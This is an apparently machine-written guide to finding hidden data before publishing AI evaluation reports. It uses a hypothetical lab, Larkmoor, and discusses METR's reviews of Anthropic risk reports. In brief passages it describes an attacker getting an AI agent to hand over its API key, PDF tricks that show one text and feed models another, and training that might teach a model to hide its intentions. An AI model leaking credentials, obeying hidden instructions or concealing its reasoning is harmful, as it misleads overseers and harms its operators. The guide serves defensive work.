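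When a department releases a spreadsheet, the UK government's *Freedom of Information guidance communication by spreadsheet* calls for a technically skilled person to test it for hidden material and for two people to review it. More than two people reviewed the PSNI's file and missed its hidden data, so the technical test matters more.

### Data about the file

Metadata is information in a file about the file itself, such as its author, the software that made it and when it was last changed. Photographs may also include where they were taken. Most metadata is unimportant, but it can undo a careful redaction. If a grader at Moss drew one of the charts in Larkmoor's report, the image file may contain the grader's username. Dates can also reveal when an evaluator first had access to an unreleased model, which METR, for one, treats as confidential.

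Even security agencies often fail to remove metadata from the files they publish. Adhatarao and Lauradoux (2021), in *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files*, collected 39,664 PDFs published by 75 security agencies in 47 countries. Only seven of the agencies had cleaned any of their files, and 65% of the cleaned files still contained sensitive information. An attacker could use the metadata to identify employees who were using outdated software and would therefore be easier to hack.

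Scientists are no better at removing hidden data. In 11% of arXiv papers, Pennekamp and colleagues found usernames that were not visible in the finished PDF. They also found GPS coordinates in 7,326 papers, and in 235 of these the coordinates marked several places within commuting distance of one another. They examined ten of the 235, and in nine the places included both research buildings and residential areas, so a stranger might be able to work out where an author lives.

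ExifTool, a free program, lists the metadata in most kinds of file and can delete it. However, it saves its changes to a PDF as an incremental update, which leaves the old metadata in the file. Larkmoor should therefore rewrite the PDF afterwards with a program such as qpdf, which copies only the parts still in use into a new file. The same applies to every chart saved as a PDF in the LaTeX source.

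### Code repositories

Developers often publish the code for an evaluation so that others can rerun it. Most keep it in a repository managed by Git, a program that makes a commit each time a developer saves a set of changes. A commit records the state of all the files, the developer's name and email address, and a short message. It also points to the previous commit, so anyone with a copy of the repository can restore any earlier version.

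Suppose a Larkmoor developer notices the answer key in the repository and deletes it:

```
git rm answers.csv
git commit -m "Remove answers"
git show HEAD~1:answers.csv
```

The first two lines delete the file and commit the deletion. The third prints the full file as it was one commit earlier. The commit message "Remove answers" also makes the deleted file easier for a stranger to find.

A developer can rewrite a Git repository's history to remove the answer key, but this changes only the developer's copy and whatever the developer then uploads. Anyone who had already copied the repository still has the old history. The hosting service may also keep the old commits for some time, and a person who knows a commit's identifier can often still open it.

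Git keeps a project's history in a hidden folder named ".git" inside the project, so uploading a compressed copy of the whole project publishes its history too. Pennekamp and colleagues found complete Git histories in 74 arXiv papers. Another 40 papers contained leftovers from network drives, which keep a hidden copy when somebody deletes a file that a program still has open.

Larkmoor should therefore leave its working repository private and build a new one for the public. It should copy the approved files, without the hidden folder, into an empty folder and start a fresh history with a single commit under the company's name. Readers can still run the code, but they lose the record of how it developed. For each update, Larkmoor should copy the approved files again instead of connecting the two repositories.

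### Storage, packages and public viewers

Publishing systems can leak files that nobody chose to release. In two accidents in March 2026, Anthropic left draft posts in a publicly accessible data store and shipped source code inside a software package, so people could get both without breaking in.

Both accidents are easy to repeat. Many content management systems give a file a public address as soon as an editor uploads it, even if no page links to it. Packaging software often includes everything in a folder except what the developer has excluded, so one forgotten exclusion can release a file by mistake. Larkmoor should keep drafts in a separate store that has no public addresses. It should also list the files to include in a package, rather than the files to exclude, and unpack the finished package to check its contents.

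Such a mistake can go unnoticed even during a security response. While responding to the May 2026 attack, METR took the exposed endpoint down, then put it back up a few days later without noticing the bug. If the database had held only published transcripts, the bug could not have leaked anything unpublished.

In a simpler and more expensive incident two months earlier, one of METR's researchers ran AI agents on a personal server, behind a login page that failed without warning. METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites, so an obscure address was no protection. The attacker asked an agent for its API key, and the agent gave it. Over the next three weeks the attacker used the key for about $600,000 worth of model usage, which the developer had granted METR for free.

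### Transcripts and logs

An agent can reveal a key or password if it can read it. During a test, for example, an agent that lists its computer's settings may print a password into the evaluation transcript. Transcripts also collect a lot of material that nobody meant to record, including file paths with usernames in them and the names of other tasks in the same folder.

Larkmoor plans to publish a random sample of the transcripts from its four ordinary test sets. If it used the same elicitation prompt throughout, that prompt is at the top of every transcript, even though the test sets seem safe. Replacing the prompt with a fixed-length label doesn't hide its length if the file also records how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model received. For example, if a log records 2,150 input tokens and the visible question accounts for 150, the prompt was about 2,000 tokens long.

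Logs are worse, because people rarely read them. Dubniczky and colleagues found passwords in logs and backup files that authors had already removed from the paper. A log from Larkmoor's marking program might contain the answer key and a line for each of the 500 questions recording whether Heron got it right, so anyone could count the lines for the hazardous set and get 58.

Larkmoor should copy only approved fields, such as the question, the answer and the mark, from the ordinary transcripts into a new file, rather than try to delete the dangerous parts of these files one by one. A short program can do the copying, but somebody still has to read the copied text, because an agent can print a password in the middle of an answer. Larkmoor should do this work on a secure machine, since every export creates another copy to protect. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes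 encrypting certain sensitive materials so that only authorised devices can open them.

For the Heron release, the full list would look like this:

| File | Where withheld content may remain | What to do before release |
|---|---|---|
| Report PDF | Author and date fields, section labels, metadata in figures | Rename the labels, delete the metadata, then rewrite the file |
| LaTeX source | Comments, skipped branches, unused files, old drafts | Delete passages by hand, run a cleaner, recompile in an empty folder and compare the PDFs |
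| Bibliography | Entries that the report never cites, private notes | Release only the compiled reference list |
| Charts and screenshots | Cropped edges, usernames, locations | Make new images from publishable numbers and strip the metadata |
| Spreadsheets | Hidden tabs, filters, remote cells, pivot tables, links | Export one approved table as CSV and read it in a text editor |
| Code repository | Earlier commits, names and email addresses, settings files with keys | Copy approved files into a new repository with one commit |
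| Ordinary transcripts | Elicitation prompt, passwords, file paths, graders' comments | Copy approved fields into a new file and read the result |
| Hazardous transcripts | Everywhere | Keep them out of the release folder and publish the counts |
| Logs and settings files | Answer key, mark for each question, token counts | Withhold them and publish a short description of the settings |
| Software package | Any file in the folder when the developer built the package | Include files by name, then unpack the package and check it |
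| Web storage | Drafts, earlier versions, files that no page links to | Use a separate public store and upload only approved files |

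## Testing and approving a release

Larkmoor now has a report without Heron's hazardous score, the elicitation prompt or Moss's name, and a folder of cleaned companion files, but it does not yet know whether the cleaning worked. The people who did it are badly placed to check, because they remember what they removed and will mostly look in the places where they removed it. Before the release, someone else has to try to recover the removed information, and Larkmoor has to make sure they test the same files it will publish.

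### The procedure in order

1. Build the public version in an empty folder, using only passages and files that a named person has approved.
2. Freeze the files. Compute a hash of each one and let nobody edit them afterwards.
3. Scan every file with several different checks.
4. Give the frozen files to somebody who did not prepare them, and have that person try to recover withheld content.
5. Record who approved which files, and on what evidence.
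6. Publish those exact files.
7. Download the live copy from outside the company and check it.

If the release fails a check, Larkmoor goes back to step 1, because a repaired file is a new file that nobody has tested.

For its code and transcripts, Larkmoor already copies in what is approved rather than removing what is not. Step 1 applies this rule to the whole release, which has five files: the report, a CSV of the four ordinary scores, the forty sample questions, the sample transcripts and the code.

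Freezing the files protects against late edits. Suppose that an hour before publication somebody corrects a typo in the working copy and exports the report again, this time with a setting that attaches the source document. The earlier tests covered only the old file. If Larkmoor recorded the hashes, the approver can see that the PDF's hash has changed and stop the release.

### Six checks

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
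|---|---|---|
| Selecting and copying text in a PDF reader | Live text under a box | Pictures, outlined letters, bookmarks, comments, earlier saves |
| Extracting text with a program | Live and invisible text on every page, and often bookmarks and metadata | Words in pictures, outlined letters, fonts with a wrong or missing letter table |
| Removing drawn boxes | Pictures and outlines under a box | Invisible text behind a scan, cropped pages, anything outside the pages |
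| Comparing with the full version | Withheld sentences that survived word for word, including ones nobody thought to list | Paraphrases, words in pictures, numbers that readers can calculate |
| Searching for forbidden terms | Known names and numbers in any file, file name or metadata field | Misspellings, synonyms, words in pictures, terms nobody listed |
| Reading with a language model | Paraphrases, hints and telling combinations of details | Whatever the software did not pass to the model, and some of what it did |

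Larkmoor should first try selecting and copying the redacted text, which takes a minute. If any redacted text can be copied, it was masked but not deleted, and Larkmoor can postpone the other tests. A tool such as X-Ray automatically finds text under drawn rectangles, but somebody still has to delete the rectangles and look at what was beneath them.

A short program can list every run of six words that the release shares with a withheld passage. This would find a paragraph of the elicitation prompt pasted into a caption, even if nobody had thought to search for that paragraph. The program needs the withheld text, so it has to run on a machine approved for restricted material.

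Larkmoor's list of forbidden terms includes Moss, its codename, the graders' usernames, distinctive phrases from the prompt, and 58. A search for 58 will also match page numbers and ordinary questions, so somebody has to check each hit. The list also needs "fifty-eight", "0.58" and "42 wrong", which all express the same score.

Language models did far better than a pattern scanner at finding sensitive comments in LaTeX source, and they can also recognize that "our colleagues at the yeast laboratory" is a hint about Moss. Larkmoor should run the model once with the private list, to search for the items on it, and once without the list, to test what an outsider could find. If the second run uncovers withheld content, the log will contain that content and should be kept in restricted storage.

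### Pages that show one thing and store another

PDF software draws a character's shape from the font but usually extracts its text using a table that translates codes into letters, and the PDF standard does not require the shape and the letter to match. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, changed one entry in such a table so that the page showed an R but a program extracted an A.

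Software can also attach replacement text to part of a page, a feature meant for screen readers and for copying:

```
/Span << /ActualText (cardamom) >> BDC
BT  /F1 12 Tf  72 700 Td  (nutmeg) Tj  ET
EMC
```

The page shows "nutmeg". A program that uses the replacement text extracts "cardamom", while one that ignores it extracts "nutmeg". Someone who overtypes a word in a PDF editor could unknowingly leave the old word in the replacement text.

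Liu and Ming searched a machine-readable version of the PDF standard for places where displayed content could differ from extracted content, using a language model to suggest candidates. They built a test file containing a harmless string for each candidate, kept the 25 that worked reliably, and ran them through 16 PDF-processing programs. Each of the 25 caused a mismatch in at least one program, but different programs failed on different files. A clean result from one extraction program is therefore weak evidence about the others.

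Several of the tricks hide no text but change the order in which programs extract it. On a page with two columns, a person may read across each row while a program reads down the left column and then down the right. If a table has a grader's first name in one column and surname in the next, a search of the extracted text for the full name will then find nothing, so Larkmoor should search for each word separately. In another test file, the page shows ABC and some programs extract CAB. A comparison of the two texts would detect this if it took letter order into account, but not if it only counted letters. Liu and Ming's claim that no check based on comparing the two texts can detect it therefore seems too strong.

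These files were built on purpose, so the results don't show how often ordinary software produces such a mismatch by accident. Some accidental mismatches are certainly common, though, because every scan with a recognised text layer has one text that people see and a separate one that software reads.

Researchers disagree about whether a PDF's extracted text or its page image deserves more attention. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) changed the letter tables in PDFs and tried the files on six platforms. Most systems that extracted the text got it wrong, while those that ran text recognition on an image of the page got it right, and the researchers recommend reading the image wherever security matters. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in PDFs, emphasises the extracted text because that is what reaches the language model. Reading the image shows what a human reader saw, but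 a publisher also has to know what a program can extract from the file, which the image won't reveal.

Suppose a chart on page 12 contains Moss's name, drawn as outlines instead of text. A search of the extracted text will miss the name, but anyone who looks at the page will see it. If the name is in the chart's replacement text instead, the search will find it but a reader won't see it. Larkmoor needs to check for both, and the most efficient way is to extract the text of each page, run text recognition on an image of the same page, and inspect any differences. Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that looks for suspicious structures in the file. It flagged all 25 tricks, but they tested it on the same files they had designed it for.

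Checking the file with a language model requires the same care. Liu and Ming sent their files to seven commercial AI services, and each service passed on the wrong text for between 12 and 21 of the 25 tricks. The result depended mainly on the software that prepares a PDF for the model, so the same model could receive different text through a company's programming interface than through its chat website. One chat website apparently read short PDFs as images and longer ones as extracted text. If Larkmoor uploads its report to a chatbot and asks whether anything sensitive is left, it won't know which version the model read. It should give the model the page images and the extracted text separately.

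### Checks that share a blind spot

If copying text out of a document misses one leak in ten, and a text-extraction program also misses one in ten, the two together miss one in a hundred only if they fail independently. They don't, because both read the same text layer, so both miss a score inside a picture.

Suppose there are 100 leaks, of which 90 are in the text layer and ten are in pictures. Each text check finds all 90. Using both still leaves ten. Now replace one of them with a person who looks only at the pictures and overlooks three in ten. On their own, this person would find just seven of the 100 leaks, but adding them to a text check leaves

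10 × 0.3 = 3 leaks.

So a poor check of something not yet examined can be worth more than a second excellent check of the same thing. For example, several people approved the Police Service of Northern Ireland's spreadsheet, but they all checked the one visible tab. Larkmoor should also find out what its tools have in common. Liu and Ming point out that newer extraction tools often wrap an older program, and two products with different names may well wrap the same one.

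### Planted markers

A publisher can measure how well its whole redaction process works by planting harmless text where sensitive text would be and checking how much of it remains in the release. Someone who will not do the redaction makes a copy of the working files and adds to it, say, 60 invented items marked for removal. These go into restricted paragraphs, speaker's notes, chart data, hidden spreadsheet tabs, LaTeX comments, image descriptions and old commits. The redactors then prepare a release from this copy in the usual way, and the person who planted the items searches the release for them.

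Suppose none survives. If the process really let through 5% of such items, the chance of seeing no survivors among 60 would be

(1 − 0.05)^60 = 0.046,

or slightly less than one in twenty. Larkmoor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 5%. As a rule of thumb, when nothing survives, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of markers. Getting it down to 1% would take about 300.

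The calculation assumes that the markers resemble real leaks. If all 60 are strings like "ZQX-0417" in the body of the report, a redactor can remove them with one search, and the test shows little about whether redactors would catch a name in a chart legend. Larkmoor should use invented laboratories, made-up scores and ordinary sentences as markers, spread them out, and not tell the redactors where the markers are. If all 60 are in one hidden tab, they will be removed or missed together, so they count as roughly one marker.

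A rate below 5% is also less comforting than it sounds. If Larkmoor withholds 40 separate items and the rate really is 5%, the chance that at least one gets out is

1 − 0.95^40 = 0.87.

The real rate may be far lower, but 60 markers are too few to establish that. The test is better at detecting a broken process than at confirming a sound one. It is most useful when a marker survives, because the marker can be traced to the step that failed. Larkmoor should then repair that step, plant new markers and run the test again, rather than just delete the surviving marker and continue.

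### Running it on the Heron report

In Larkmoor's rehearsal, one of the 60 markers, an invented score, survives in the description that a screen reader reads aloud in place of a chart. The designer had drawn a new chart from the publishable numbers but pasted in the old description. The page looked right, and copying its text did not reveal the marker. In the real release, the description would have listed all five of Heron's scores, including the 58. Larkmoor now rewrites every description from scratch, repeats the rehearsal with new markers, finds that none survive, and then builds and freezes the real release.

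The scans of the frozen files produce a few dozen hits on "58", all harmless. A colleague from another team then has two days to work out what is missing, using the files, an AI agent, and everything Larkmoor has published. She isn't told what to look for. She records everything she tries so that, if she finds nothing, others can judge how much weight to give that result.

She finds one real problem. Larkmoor removed the key terms from its example of a hazardous question, but an agent searching the web finds an old newsletter in which the Quillfeather Institute described the same question more fully. Scanning Larkmoor's own files would not have caught this. Larkmoor replaces the example and starts again from step 1. On the second attempt, her best estimate of the hazardous score is "somewhere between 32 and 71", which is as much as Larkmoor meant to reveal.

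She hands in her guesses in writing, and somebody with access to the full report marks them without showing her the results. If she learned which guesses were right, she could work out the rest by elimination, and Larkmoor would have one more person who knew the secrets.

### Signing off and going live

The approver should be one named person who is free to refuse and is not responsible for the launch date. The record they sign should list each file's hash, the checks run, the tool versions, how long the outside attempt lasted, what it found, and any risk Larkmoor accepted.

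A New York court required something similar in *United States v. Maxwell* (Engelmayer, 2025), where the Justice Department had asked to release grand jury transcripts and other records from the criminal prosecution. According to the department's letter to Congress, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), the US Attorney in Manhattan had to certify that the records had been rigorously reviewed and that the review had identified none whose release would clearly invade a victim's privacy. This wording is sensible because it commits a named official to a statement about what the review did and found, which the official can know, rather than to a promise that no leak exists.

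After Larkmoor publishes the files, someone should download them from outside the company's network, without logging in, and recompute the hashes. Web hosts sometimes compress files, make preview images or convert documents to another format. If a hash has changed, Larkmoor has to scan the altered file too. The same person should read the web page the files appear on, including the preview text for shared links, and try the addresses of earlier drafts.

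### Review under a deadline

Larkmoor can repeat its checks as often as it likes because it has five files and sets its own timetable. The Justice Department had neither advantage when it released its records on Jeffrey Epstein. Its review had more layers than Larkmoor's, but it still left in material that should have been redacted and redacted material that should have been released.

The law that forced the release passed in November 2025 and gave the department 30 days to comply. It required the records to be in a searchable, downloadable database, as the judge explains in *Phang v. Blanche* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). On December 31, more than a week after the deadline, the review had grown to 5.2 million files and more than 400 lawyers, according to Fortune (2025). In an early January court filing, the department said over two million documents were still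 under review, as Hill reported for ABC News in *Epstein files* (2026).

On January 30 the department published more than three million pages and declared the job done. It told Congress that it had collected over six million pages and that more than 500 people had done the first review. Shared equally, that is

6,000,000 ÷ 500 = 12,000 pages each,

or about 460 a day for every day between the department's written instructions of January 4 and the release. This is a crude estimate, since some people had started earlier and many pages were duplicates, but it gives an idea of how long a reviewer could spend on a page.

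Later checks were less extensive. Forty specialist lawyers checked samples of the first reviewers' work and reported common errors back to them. Sampling finds common errors but often misses rare ones. If one page in 10,000 exposes a victim, a random sample of 1,000 pages has less than a 10% chance of including such a page, while three million pages would contain about 300. Lawyers in New York therefore also searched the court-protected material for victims' names and read the most sensitive categories. A separate team in southern Florida had 36 first reviewers, ten second reviewers and a final round of searches.

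A name search can find only names that are on its list and in text that software can read. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026) warned reviewers that the software's highlighting of victims' names could miss misspellings and did not work on Excel or image files. The list also changed during the review as victims' lawyers supplied more names, so pages reviewed before a name was added would need another search.

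Reviewers could skip redaction for any document they tagged as a duplicate or as irrelevant. This saves a lot of work and is safe as long as those documents never reach the public folder. But if someone applies the wrong tag, or a duplicate is later restored to the release, the file is published without redactions. The Justice Department also argued that it could withhold some handwritten FBI notes as duplicates of typed reports, but the judge noted that it had already published nearly 100 redacted examples of such notes from other interviews (Jana, 2026, *Justice Department Appeals Order to Release Epstein FBI Interview Notes*).

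The department told Congress that inconsistencies were "inevitable" at this volume, and it was right. In February, Republican and Democratic lawmakers who had seen the unredacted files said the department had wrongly blacked out parts of them, according to ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026). The lawyer and journalist Katie Phang sued in April, and in June Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the department to unredact several files or explain why it could not (CBS News, *Judge orders DOJ to either unredact more Epstein files or explain why*).

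In November 2026, the department filed a declaration from its chief technology officer that named the review software, Everlaw, and described a second round of review. Phang also pointed to instructions for applying redactions in batches, according to Raw Story's *DOJ's 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026). She cited a document in which Epstein's own email address had been redacted, and complained that details identifying survivors had been released. Phang is the plaintiff and wants the review to look bad, but the email address is a fair example of a mistake, because the January instructions required reviewers to redact email addresses in general and leave Epstein's visible. A batch redaction of everything that looks like an email address would produce this mistake, though a tired reviewer could also have made it by hand. Everlaw has AI features, but it is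 unclear whether the reviewers used them.

The department also struggled to show how it had made its decisions. On November 9, Sullivan found that the documents it cited did not explain why it had excluded foreign-language records or taken six months to publish its report on the redactions, Jana reports. Raw Story's *Buried detail in Trump DOJ’s Epstein declaration renders it 'worthless'* (2026) reports that later that month, the lawyer Michael Popok said the record the department then filed was a page and a half long and left out nine training videos. Popok also said that the declaration was not under penalty of perjury, although Raw Story's earlier article had called it sworn. Popok's reading is hostile, but the department would have had much less to reconstruct in November if it had had a signed record from January.

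The department left out the foreign-language pages because first-level reviewers couldn't judge them. Leaving out unchecked pages is the right default for Larkmoor, but the department had a legal duty to publish. Sullivan ordered it to start reviewing the pages, and on October 28 an appeals court refused to pause that order, finding no irreparable harm in merely beginning a review, according to The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026). The department maintains that the law does not cover those pages and that Phang has no right to sue.

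An AI developer's deadline is usually the launch of the model. California's SB 53 requires a summary of the risk assessment at that point, and a summary is quick to test. Larkmoor can publish a short report on launch day and add the transcripts and code once they have passed every check. If it releases everything at once, any delay earlier in the schedule will leave less time for the final checks.

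### When a release fails

Suppose a reader emails Larkmoor the day after publication to say that one of the sample transcripts contains the elicitation prompt and the name of a grader at Moss.

Larkmoor should take the files down before it discusses anything else, and whoever is on duty needs the authority to do this without asking. With the Northern Ireland police list, almost all of the delay was in noticing the problem and acting on it, not in getting the website to hide the file. Larkmoor should remove all five files, because a mistake in one suggests similar mistakes in the others. It should keep an exact private copy and the download logs to work out what leaked and roughly how many people have it.

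The publisher should then ask web archives, search engines and any site that mirrors its files to delete their copies. It should still plan as though somebody has kept one, as people did with the Manafort filing.

Courts offer limited help in recovering material released by mistake. In October 2026 Uber asked a federal appeals court to let it take back 42 documents that it had mistakenly handed over during a second review for legal privilege. One judge doubted the request and asked why it shouldn't be "an example of lessons learned", according to Law360's *'Lessons Learned': 9th Circ. Judge Doubts Uber Clawback Bid*. That was only a remark at a hearing, but Uber at least knew who had its documents, which a publisher may not know after a public release.

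Larkmoor should then telephone the people the leak exposes, Moss and the grader, before it makes any public statement, since the statement will send people looking for the file. It should tell them exactly what was visible and for how long, so that they can judge the danger. If the grader lives in Britain or the European Union, data protection law generally gives Larkmoor 72 hours from discovering the leak to tell the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anybody at risk. The regulator will probably ask how it happened and what will change. The judge in the Indivior case wanted the same explanation from the lawyers, and the ICO fined the Northern Ireland police even though their leak was accidental.

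Larkmoor also has to work out what the leaked content lets somebody do, because that determines how drastic the response should be. If only the hazardous score had leaked, Larkmoor could probably publish it. It cannot take back the grader's name, but it can offer the grader help with security. The elicitation prompt is the most urgent problem because it works on a model that customers are using. Larkmoor should test it against Heron's current filters that day, block it and close variants of it, and restrict the hazardous topic entirely if the block fails. It should try the prompt on other companies' models only with their agreement, and warn them privately if it works. If Heron's weights were public, the filters would not help, and Larkmoor would have to revise its published judgement of the risk.

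Larkmoor should publish the correction once the files are down and the people at risk know. It should state what kind of content got out, when, and whether the report's conclusions change, without naming the transcript or describing the prompt. Larkmoor should run the whole procedure again on the repaired files, put them at new addresses, and log the change. Staff should neither confirm nor deny readers' guesses about what leaked.

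Before the next release, whoever plants the markers should put several in the place where this leak got through.

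## Telling readers what was removed and letting someone check

Larkmoor marks each gap in its published report with a short label such as "[removed: elicitation method]". These labels are too short to explain why Larkmoor removed something or whether its conclusions depend on it, and readers need to know both. Readers also need to be told about material that left no gap because it was never in the report, such as the hazardous transcripts.

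A redaction statement puts this information in one place. Without it, readers can't tell a redaction from an oversight, which was the problem with the missing human scores in the developers' reports from spring 2025. They may assume that Larkmoor hid a bad result and distrust the whole report, or miss the gap and trust the report too much.

### A statement for the Heron report

Larkmoor's statement might read like this:

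> Larkmoor removed five kinds of material from the public version of the Heron report and labeled every cut. It withheld the hazardous questions, answers and transcripts because they could help someone cause serious harm, but kept one question without its key terms, along with counts of refusals and grading errors. It also withheld the exact score on the hazardous set, which could help someone choose a model to misuse. The score lies between the novices' 31 and the experts' 72. The main conclusion depends on both the hazardous material and the exact score. Larkmoor withheld the wording of the elicitation prompt because it still works on Heron, but the report gives the methods, the hours spent and the points gained. The claim that the testers tried hard depends on the prompt. Larkmoor also withheld most of the ordinary questions and transcripts, so that future models cannot learn the answers,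 and the name of the laboratory that graded the answers, at the laboratory's request. No conclusion depends on these. A government institute had the full report, the prompt and every hazardous transcript for four weeks, and has published its own findings. Larkmoor could remove hazardous details and names from those findings but could not change or block them. It removed one name. Larkmoor will keep the full text for at least five years, and the code below commits Larkmoor to the annex that the institute holds.

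Three sentences in the statement disclose that a claim depends on something readers can't see. These sentences show readers which claims they are taking on trust and what to ask the institute about, but a publisher will be tempted to leave them out.

It also gives a specific reason for each removal. "Public safety" could be the reason for withholding both the questions and the prompt, but only the prompt becomes safe to publish once Heron's filters catch it. A reader who knows the specific reason can ask a year later whether it still applies.

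The statement could itself reveal redacted information, so it has to go through the same checks as the rest of the report. Naming the hazardous topic more precisely than the report does would undo some of the redaction. Larkmoor should also print a statement in every report, even when it has removed nothing. Otherwise readers could infer from the first report with a statement that something had changed.

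### What Anthropic has marked as missing

Anthropic has published more about its own redactions than most developers. At the front of its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed some text because of misuse risk and commercial secrecy, the same reasons it later gave in its report covering Mythos Preview. It had shown all of the redacted text to METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, and made the text available to technical employees more broadly.

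Letting employees read the full text is a useful safeguard that takes little effort. Someone who worked on a test is well placed to notice if the public version misdescribes it. METR asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about the report, and Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks.

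That opening statement gives two reasons for all the redactions together. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 explains each of its five redactions in a separate footnote, and METR checked them one by one. METR found that one of the four passages labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. It would have labelled the fifth passage "public safety and operational security" instead of public safety alone. It also thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. METR could make these small complaints publicly only because each passage had a stated reason to compare with its content.

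Larger removals are harder to label well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) redacts the text of an appendix and also its heading in the contents list, so the list doesn't show what the appendix covers. A vague heading such as "Further detail on safeguards" would have shown honest readers which conclusions to be careful with.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic redacted an entire incident. It had asked Claude, its own model, to review the assessment, and it published the review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude took 24 minutes and began by disclosing its conflict of interest. It judged the redacted incident to be among the most informative about the model's alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

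A model that reviews its own maker is a weak check, since the maker trained it and chose what to show it. But any reviewer could raise the model's objection about any large redaction. Before withholding an item completely, the publisher should try writing it without the names, dates and technical details, and ask someone who has read the original whether the short version is safe and still tells readers anything. Anthropic's rules may lead it to do this, since its updated safety policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, according to the investing platform Webull.

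### Removals that leave no gap

A rule about disclosing redactions doesn't cover evidence that was never in the document. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that this section contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including an internal staff survey and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reader who looked only for redactions would have found none and might have concluded that the section included all the evidence.

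Larkmoor's statement therefore covers everything it withheld, including the transcripts that were never part of the report.

Wording can also hide information without leaving a visible gap. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

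The public wording was defensible, because 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic believed the figure was if anything too high. But it left out the company's doubt, which matters most when an estimate is so close to a threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

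Larkmoor's band for Heron could mislead in the same way. If Heron had scored 71, "between the novices' 31 and the experts' 72" would still be true, but most readers would imagine a score somewhere in the middle. The actual score of 58 is

(58 − 31) ÷ (72 − 31) = 0.66,

or about two-thirds of the way from novice to expert, so the band is reasonably fair. Readers can't work that out for themselves, so the institute should be free to object if it thinks the band gives the wrong impression. More generally, someone who has read both versions should compare every conclusion in the public report with its counterpart in the full one, and flag any that sounds surer.

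### What METR's reviews have caught

Anthropic asked METR to answer four questions about the pilot report's redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The first two were what kind of material Anthropic had removed and how much, and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. The other two were whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction was material, meaning that it bore on a point where METR substantively disagreed with the report.

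METR found the redactions fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the status of internal research. METR agreed that all the redacted material was either hazardous or commercially sensitive, and thought Anthropic had struck a reasonable balance. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers could assume the rest was intact.

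METR asked for one improvement. Anthropic had redacted the information it used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between one model and the next, which METR considered important to the argument. In the final report, Anthropic still withheld the figures but told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods as well as more hardware. Readers could then see that evidence existed on this point and who had looked at it. METR could not directly verify the estimate.

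METR found the more important problems by asking questions rather than by reading the redacted passages. During the pilot review, it sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One concerned whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

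Something similar happened with the staff survey in the February 2026 report. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none believed it met the threshold. Five had at first given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. It came out in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR concluded that the published sentence was inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

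Neither error was in a redacted passage. Someone who received only the unredacted report, and could not ask about it, would probably have missed both. So besides the annex, Larkmoor should give the institute the transcripts, a contact who must answer its questions, and permission to speak to the people who ran the test. METR got that kind of permission in 2025, but at the time of writing had managed to interview only one employee.

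### Who can change or block the review

A reviewer can catch a self-serving redaction and still be unable to tell anyone, because the review contains confidential information and the company usually gets to read it first. The terms of these reviews have varied a good deal.

| METR publication | Company's power over it | Changes METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 report, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | Cuts that did not affect the conclusions, listed later in a forum comment |
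| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed it before publication | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, November 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | None to conclusions or tone |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Anthropic could veto it | One minor point reworded |
| Automated R&D review, May 2026 | Anthropic could veto it | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four companies could withhold their own information or drop out | Only cuts that mattered to the conclusions |
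| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact it | No redactions, minor wording changes |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

OpenAI's approval of METR's reports is the clearest case of a company having the final say. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential material and not judge METR's conclusions. But METR also warns that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI still required review and approval in June 2026, when METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol.

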